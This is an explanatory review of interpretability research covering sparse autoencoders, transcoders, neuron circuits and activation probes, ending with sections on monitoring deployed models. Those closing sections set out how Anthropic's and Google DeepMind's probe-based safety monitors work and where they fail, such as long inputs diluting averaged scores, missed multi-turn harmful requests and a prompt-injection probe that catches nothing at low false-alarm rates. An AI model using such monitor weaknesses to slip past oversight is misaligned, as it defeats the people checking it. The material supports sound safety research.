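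An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work than in a detector, where every missed case is a failure. Once a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about some topic get more clicks, they can label the headlines for that topic directly and check. They no longer need the feature, so it doesn't matter if it missed half of the cases.

The division between the two kinds of task is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs for discovery. Using one feature, they found many ungrammatical sentences that a widely used dataset had labelled as grammatical. Using another, they found that the AI-written examples in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text ended in a full stop more often. They noticed both problems first with SAEs but later found them with an ordinary linear probe too, so a simpler method could have worked.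 They also acknowledge that an SAE can separate several independent causes, while a single probe gives only one overall direction.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out using SAEs for named concepts, and they cite some newer positive results for that use. Their main argument doesn't require that features be the model's own units, because any large set of interpretable directions could suggest useful hypotheses, even if another training run would produce a different set. But the dictionary can only suggest concepts for which it has a feature or a recognisable combination of features, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing suspicious is there.

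### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts seem to need more than the one direction that the tests so far assume. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single direction would put the days in a line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, also found smooth curves or surfaces for temperatures, ages, years and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly too, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

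An SAE can still reconstruct a circle, in more than one way. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Because feature values can't be negative, two directions can reach only the points between them. Covering the whole plane takes at least three directions, and three spaced 120° apart are enough, though none of the three features stands for a particular day. Bhalla and colleagues call this solution "capture", meaning that the whole curve shares a small group of features that work like a set of coordinates.

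The SAE could also learn seven features, one pointing at each day, which the researchers call "shattering". Each feature has a clear label, but nothing in the dictionary shows that the days form a circle. The L1 penalty favours this solution. With three directions, a day halfway between two of them needs both features at a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ, compared with λ if the day has its own feature.

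Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features were active at a time. With fewer active features, the SAEs split the shapes into pieces, and with more, many overlapping features responded to each point, which the researchers call "dilution".

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a curve well took many more features than the curve had dimensions. Some features for calendar years were active on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one temperature feature that responded to cold weather and another that responded to extreme heat. Each feature's label is right for its part of the curve,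 but someone who read the labels one at a time might not realise that both features belong to a single scale.

This gives another explanation for why features differ between runs. A temperature scale has no natural dividing points, so two SAEs can divide it at different points and reconstruct it equally well. Different runs would recover the same scale but divide it into different pieces, as with the crowded plane in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues.

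Researchers can try to regroup features that each capture part of one concept. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how strongly the activity of one predicted the activity or inactivity of another, after adjusting for how often each was active. This can link features that belong together even if they are never active at once, such as those for different temperatures. The method recovered the known groups for temperature and colour, and found an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work. The researchers consider their method a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

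A curved representation causes more trouble for steering than for detection. Raising the value of a "Wednesday" feature moves the activation outwards from the circle, not along it towards Thursday, which may be one reason why steering with single features often works badly. For detection, on the evenly spaced circle, a direction that points at Wednesday gives a score of 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for every other day. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Wednesday from every other day, even though the model's own unit is the circle and not that direction.

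## Neurons reconsidered, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers mostly used SAE or transcoder features to trace how a language model arrives at an answer, because they thought neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues noticed that earlier work had compared these features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which comes after the down-projection and so has no privileged basis. They repeated the comparison with the values before the down-projection, which are the neurons.

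### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task, together with the connections between them. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher score than "has". Let m(S) be the difference between these two scores when the units in a set S keep their normal activations and the researchers mean-ablate all the others. For a circuit C,

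faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all except C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose the difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

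There are too many possible circuits to test them all, so the researchers gave each unit an attribution score and kept the units with the highest scores. To compute the scores, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They multiplied the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m, which is how fast m rises with that activation.

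A gradient can be misleading because the model's response isn't linear. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which needs only one gradient. If a nonlinearity multiplies its input by 0.9 on a given sentence, RelP treats it as a fixed multiplication by 0.9. RelP also corrects for double counting in gated MLP layers. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, the gradient method assigns each factor 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12, so RelP halves both. The researchers evaluated the resulting circuits on the original model, so a poor approximation could lead them to a worse circuit but couldn't inflate its score.

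With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, neuron circuits were as small as SAE feature circuits. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did far better than output coordinates in two Gemma 2 models.

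The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic. The sentences follow four templates, so a neuron's other meanings may never come up. The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. When the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons in a circuit have recognisable roles by asking the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already used transcoders to trace how a different model answers this kind of question.

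The attribution method found 257 important neurons. Arora and colleagues read Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. They sorted the 23 into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: the word "capital", the word "state", the city of Dallas, the state of Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Some of this agreement may come from selecting the neurons by hand. The labels are also loose. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

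Steering is a better test. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all but "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

One "say a capital" neuron, described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. In most of 50 questions of the same kind, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

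Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change the model's answers as its description implied. But their test was harder, because changing a neuron had to produce a particular new answer, such as the year 2001. The "say a capital" neuron controls whether the model takes the last reasoning step, but not which capital it names.

### Splitting neurons by sign and ignoring weak activations

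The "say a capital" neuron does its work when its activation is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explained why the sign matters so much in gated layers. Such a neuron has two lists of input weights, called gate and up. If g and u are the dot products of the layer's input with these lists, the neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) · u

where σ is a nonlinearity that is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is very negative. A strong activation therefore usually needs a large positive g, and its sign is the sign of u. When g and u are about equally large, the activation changes fastest along the sum of the two weight lists if u is positive, and along their difference if u is negative. The sum and the difference are nearly perpendicular. One neuron thus responds to two almost unrelated input directions, such as the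 Llama neuron that was positive on text about the East Coast and negative on text about the Pacific Northwest. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

They also keep only the strongest activations in each layer for each token, usually the top 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. A fixed threshold for the whole model wouldn't work, because in some models the typical activation grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

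They then tested how distinct the units' meanings were. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit a further excerpt activated. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts were those that activated each unit most, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations. Transcoder features therefore keep their meaning at lower activations, where neurons start to mix several meanings. This fits what Elhage and colleagues had found in their SoLU models, where a single meaning at strong activations was a poor guide to what a neuron responded to at weaker ones.

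According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already shown that thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same answers through neurons and through transcoder features, the two methods often picked out units that seemed to do the same thing. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder weights had a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with one of a neuron's two input directions, and its output direction met the same threshold with that neuron's output direction. These matches are much closer than chance would produce. In a model with 2,560 dimensions and 20,480 signed neurons per layer, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine similarity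 of only about 0.09.

They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows one series for Gemma 3. The columns for 0.6 are for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and those for 0.7 give an average over the second half.

| Model | Neuron features in dictionary (0.6) | Their share of activations (0.6) | Neuron features in dictionary (0.7) | Their share of activations (0.7) |
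|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, though their share grows with model size because larger models have more neurons and the dictionaries stayed the same size. They are active more than ten times as often as other features, so they account for about half or more of all activations in late layers. By the stricter count, they accounted for more than half of late-layer activations in 7 of the 13 transcoders. The lowest figure was 14%, for the smallest Qwen model. The first layers of Gemma 3 4B had almost no neuron features.

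Neuron features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, using different random starts. With 32,000 features per transcoder, 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those (78%) were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those (48%) were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of reproducible features, to about the number of signed neurons in the layer.

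This result depends on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four out of five reproducible features were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for this group, which is the best evidence in their work that learned dictionaries can find stable units that are not neurons.

TopK training also explains some of the instability of the other features. After 15,000 training steps, the encoder weights of these features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with about zero for neuron features. Many had barely moved, which helps explain why different starting values produced different features.

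Another test compared the transcoder with the MLP layer's local computation. For a given token, the layer's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. The transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of one contribution from each active feature. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave almost exactly the same figure, and all other features together gave about 0.05. The strongest neurons, without any transcoder, did as well or better.

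This test doesn't necessarily penalise features that combine several neurons. Suppose two neurons are equally active and their directions are perpendicular. A copy of either neuron and a single feature that averages the two would each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the neurons' joint Jacobian. If the other features were accurate summaries of small groups of active neurons, they should have scored better. However, a Jacobian describes only the effect of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well each kind of feature predicts the effect of larger ones.

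Case studies mostly supported the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that wrote to the same part of the activation space, 63 of them closely aligned with the neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 24 less aligned features had no noticeable effect, and they consider these features artefacts of training. But removing only the 63 aligned features reduced accuracy just to 75.2%, so the other 24 seem able to make up for much of the loss. Seven of the eight clearest features that track position in a line of text also followed a single neuron.

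Shabalin and Piotrowski also used neurons to study a behaviour more relevant to safety. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced which neurons responded to a steering direction for distress and had Claude Haiku filter them, which left 41 candidates, including neurons for apologies and guilt. When they reversed and amplified these neurons' effect on the residual stream, the share of conversations that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10 for frustration fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

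### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders reconstruct the MLP layer's output much more accurately than its strongest neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, the top neurons alone did worse than a constant guess. The researchers then trained a linear correction for the neurons' combined output. With it, the neurons still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. But this comparison favours neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions and gave the transcoders no such help.

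On the 113 detection tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used for SAEs, the best single neuron did slightly better than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested. The exceptions were tasks about particular word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 common word pairs. For each pair, they chose the unit in the first six layers that best separated text containing the pair from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair.

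In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. Still, the best neuron in each layer ranked a text with the pair above a text without it at least 85% of the time, on average. These neurons responded more to the pair than to either word alone, but even more to something else. A neuron can therefore do well on a detection task without carrying the concept in its strongest activations, which are the ones Shabalin and Piotrowski treat as meaningful.

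The transcoder's success also depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed for only 2.6% of pairs, while one trained to also work with just the first part of its dictionary passed for 21.7%. Neurons passed for 0.6%. Even so, the result agrees with earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, in which no single neuron could identify "social security" but three together could. Word pairs in early layers seem to be a real case of superposition.

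The models in these tests had 1 to 27 billion parameters, and all were dense except in the word-pair test. In a dense model, every token passes through the same MLP layers. Nearly all were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The text was mostly English, and only language models judged interpretability. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked only at strong activations on single tokens, so they would miss a concept that a model spreads over many weak activations or over several tokens.

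### Why the 2024 comparison found so few matches

These results seem to conflict with those of Templeton and colleagues, who found that 82% of the SAE features they sampled in Claude 3 Sonnet had no closely matching neuron, but the two studies looked at different parts of the model. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, partly because a model may spread a feature over neurons in several layers. The residual stream adds up the contributions of these neurons, so an SAE can find a direction there that no single neuron matches. A transcoder describes one MLP layer at a time, so its features are more likely to resemble that layer's neurons. Templeton and colleagues also studied the middle of the model, where neuron features are only starting to become common.

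The result also depends on what we count. Templeton and colleagues counted dictionary entries, so a feature active once in a million tokens counted as much as one that is always active. By that measure, more than 90% of the features in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder also match no neuron. The figure of over half appears only when we count activations.

The two studies also defined a match differently. Templeton and colleagues used the correlation between activations, which weak activity can lower. In the earlier example, two neurons that jumped to 10 on the same 0.1% of tokens had a correlation of 0.09, because both also varied randomly on all the others. Replacing one neuron with a feature that is exactly zero on the other tokens raises the correlation to √(0.1/1.1), or 0.30, which is the cut-off that Templeton and colleagues reported. A typical neuron feature is also active only about a third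 as often as its neuron, which lowers the correlation further.

Comparing weights avoids this problem but can exaggerate the similarity. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to a neuron's direction has about half of its squared length in other directions, so the two units can respond differently to an input that lies mostly in those directions.

Both findings can be true because most entries in a large dictionary are not neurons, but in the later MLP layers of several open models, many of the entries that are active most often are close to neurons. It is unclear whether this also holds for Claude 3 Sonnet, since correlations are not enough to determine it. A commenter in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* pointed out that 18% of the features had a correlation above 0.3 with a neuron, which makes sense if some neurons are monosemantic.

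### Small groups of neurons

Some concepts seem to need more than one neuron but far fewer than a whole layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "red" and "ted". None of them is specific to "red", but red is what they have in common. A TopK transcoder had learned features that were active only on "red". Their output directions were roughly weighted sums of these neurons and one or two others.

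Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, search for such groups directly. They record a layer's neurons on many tokens and arrange the activations in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature with a weight for every neuron, and the method keeps only the largest weights. Y gives the strength of each feature on each token. These strengths can't be negative, so a feature can be added to an activation but not subtracted from it. Y also shows which tokens a feature came from, which makes the feature easier to label.

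Shafran and colleagues compared this method, using 100 features per layer, with published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Its features detected concepts about as well as SAE features and steered the models better in every layer tested. They often steered at least as well as directions fitted to labelled examples. The researchers tried several steering strengths for every method and used the best result. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 50.

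The days of the week show how such groups are built. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days share some neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 points and lowered the scores for all the other days except Wednesday. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised the score for "Tuesday" by only 0.5 points.

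Someone who examined one of the common neurons might call it polysemantic because it responds to all seven days, although "day of the week" is itself a concept. To detect a particular day, one would need to read both kinds of neuron. But Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer, far fewer than a typical SAE has, so it is unclear how much of a layer such groups can explain.

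### Models with clearer neurons

Another option, which was also the aim of the SoLU experiments, is to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active for each token pass on their values. The rest are exactly zero, so the model can't represent features in weak activations, as the SoLU models apparently did.

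A language model used descriptions of 100 random neurons from the sparse model to judge whether excerpts would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 67% for neurons from an ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sparsity rather than width. Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons could stay polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time, but in their example the model had fewer neurons than contexts to distinguish.

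Korznikov and colleagues also used their model to check how well other methods recover neurons that are known to be meaningful. The best-matching transcoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the neurons' output directions, compared with 0.47 for the best-matching SAE features. This supports using transcoders rather than SAEs to describe MLP layers, but it also suggests that a transcoder can miss many of a layer's true units even when these are single neurons.

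In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall performance.

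In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The circuit has nine connections. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections in total, so they are also used in other computations, and some parts of the circuit are not monosemantic on the full training data.

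Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. One model determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause the model to leave out a closing bracket. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

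*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights in such models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues found these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary model layer by layer, translating between the two models' activations.

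Mixture-of-experts models already have some of this sparsity, which they use to save compute. They replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used sparse probes to compare these models with dense ones on 58 concepts. In the experts, a single neuron often detected a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons did, while in dense models it often did much worse than the group. The experts' advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token, and it held even against a dense model that used seven times as many parameters per token.

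The comparison somewhat favors the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert's neurons only on the tokens the router sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also picked the best result from every expert in every layer, which gave these models more chances to succeed. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues reporting that the active units in such models remain polysemantic.

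Researchers can also design a model's experts to be interpretable. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose experts have sparse activations and whose router prefers the experts with the sparsest activations. The model predicted text better than GPT-2 and scored higher on interpretability than SAE features.

The word-pair test gives some independent support for experts. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the chosen neuron's top-activating text contained the word pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with less than 1% in the dense models. Experts also leave less room for a learned dictionary to improve on neurons. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B, another mixture-of-experts model, has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. A transcoder trained on that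 layer contained copies of only about a quarter of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

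## Monitoring a concept chosen in advance

The dispute over neurons and dictionaries matters less to someone who already knows what to watch for. A company that wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks needs a score that is high on those requests and low on everything else. That score can come from one neuron, fifty neurons, or a direction that no SAE has found.

### From labelled examples to a direction

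The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations for examples with the concept, average those for examples without it, and subtract the second average from the first. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the formula w = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages. The other common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels as well as possible.

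The two methods can give different directions. In the earlier example, a dog adds (1, 0) to the activation and a car adds (0.8, 0.6). If cars are equally common in pictures with and without dogs, subtracting the averages cancels them out and leaves the dog's direction, (1, 0). Logistic regression would move towards the better detector, (1, −4/3). According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the difference between averages is more causally involved in a model's outputs than a logistic-regression probe is. When measuring accuracy, however, the paper corrects the difference for variation within each group, which in this example would also turn it towards (1, −4/3).

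Either method can work with polysemantic neurons, because the weights on other neurons can cancel their responses to unrelated concepts. Monitoring a chosen concept also doesn't require a complete dictionary of features. About 40% of London boroughs had no feature in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but a researcher with labelled texts about one of those boroughs could still have fitted a probe for it.

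### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor raises an alarm when the probe's score passes a threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

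Suppose a probe ranks 100 harmless conversations and 10 harmful ones from most to least suspicious. Five harmless ones come first, then all ten harmful ones, then the other 95 harmless ones. Each harmful conversation outranks 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold just below the harmful group catches all ten, with a false positive rate of 5%. But if the operator can accept a rate of only 1%, at most one harmless conversation may be flagged, and the monitor misses all ten harmful ones.

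Operators often need very low false positive rates because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that detects 90% of them with a 1% false positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

### A probe that screens all of Claude's traffic

One solution is to follow up each alarm with a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The baseline was an "exchange classifier", a fine-tuned language model that reads both the user's prompt and Claude's response. It worked well, but running it on all traffic took 50% more compute than the previous generation of safeguards.

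In the new system, a linear probe reads Claude's activations while Claude writes. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe worked best when it read every layer at once, so its direction lay in the combined space of all the layers. A probe needs little extra computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. The researchers estimated that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

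Training the probe was harder than fitting a direction to two groups of examples, because each label applied to a whole exchange but the probe had to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can start with the same innocuous text, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm on that shared opening. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest estimates of harm. The probe could then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while training heavily penalised a high estimate anywhere in a harmless exchange. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not set off an alarm.

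If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can have more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In a month-long test on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

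| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of this, because using two stages, newer models and better software had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4 before the system with the probe cut it by a further factor of eight. The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is well below the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its first version in 2025, but slightly above the exchange classifier's 0.038%. The evidence that the new system is also harder to break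 is weak, because testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the exchange classifier.

The probe also improved accuracy. On its own it caught harmful exchanges almost as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining it with the Haiku classifier corrected more mistakes than adding another external classifier did, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's. But harmful exchanges that the probe fails to escalate never reach the second stage, so the probe's threshold for escalation has to be low.

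The right threshold also depends on how much harm a miss could do. In July 2026, Anthropic described a "safety margin" for the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block many harmless ones. Anthropic made this margin larger than it had for earlier models, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

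### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that a probe can also fail because of how it combines scores from different tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they tested probes that read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests can look much like ordinary security work, such as checking code for vulnerabilities.

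The standard linear probe averages its score over all n tokens:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each token of harmless code scores −1. A harmful request of 100 tokens averages 5, but adding 900,000 tokens of code lowers the average to about −1, almost the same as for the code alone.

The researchers trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on inputs that were often close to a million tokens long:

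| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention, highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first and third probes learn their direction in the same way, but the third takes the highest value of a moving average instead of the average over the whole input. The direction could therefore still pick out harmful requests in long inputs, but averaging over the whole input had hidden them. However, taking the highest value gives a long input many chances to set off a false alarm. The third probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

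The researchers chose the fourth probe for further tests. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, then uses ten "heads" that learn which tokens to weight most. It takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens, and the highest average is its final score. No single direction in the model's activations gives this score. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, so we can't assume that a deployed monitor reads just one direction. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for sabotage and deception that range from a linear probe on one token to a small transformer that reads many tokens and several layers.

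Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with a language model. Their system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. The language model classifies only the requests in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

A combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request. The uncertainty was large enough that most of the combinations they compared had overlapping error bars. The probe alone missed 8.6% of short harmful requests, the same as Flash, but it missed 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash.

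### A high AUROC with no detections

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. One problem is that a probe can rank cases well but still be useless at the false positive rate its operator needs, as in the example with 100 harmless conversations.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model acting as an agent, just after it had received data containing a malicious instruction. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao set the threshold on separate cases, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%, then kept it fixed. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at that threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts.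 With a threshold meant for a 10% false positive rate, it caught four.

There are several reasons not to generalise from this result. The AUROC and the detection rate aren't directly comparable, because the first ranks individual attempts and the second counts whole cases. The probe was also a secondary one, which averaged activations over the whole input. The main probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting. The number of cases was two below the minimum Gao had set in advance. On two other datasets, monitors that combined activations with text features had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting.

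Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor checks a harmless task n times, and each check has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, this is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. In practice the checks are rarely independent, so the true figure could be lower or somewhat higher. An operator who reviews whole tasks needs to measure false alarms per task.

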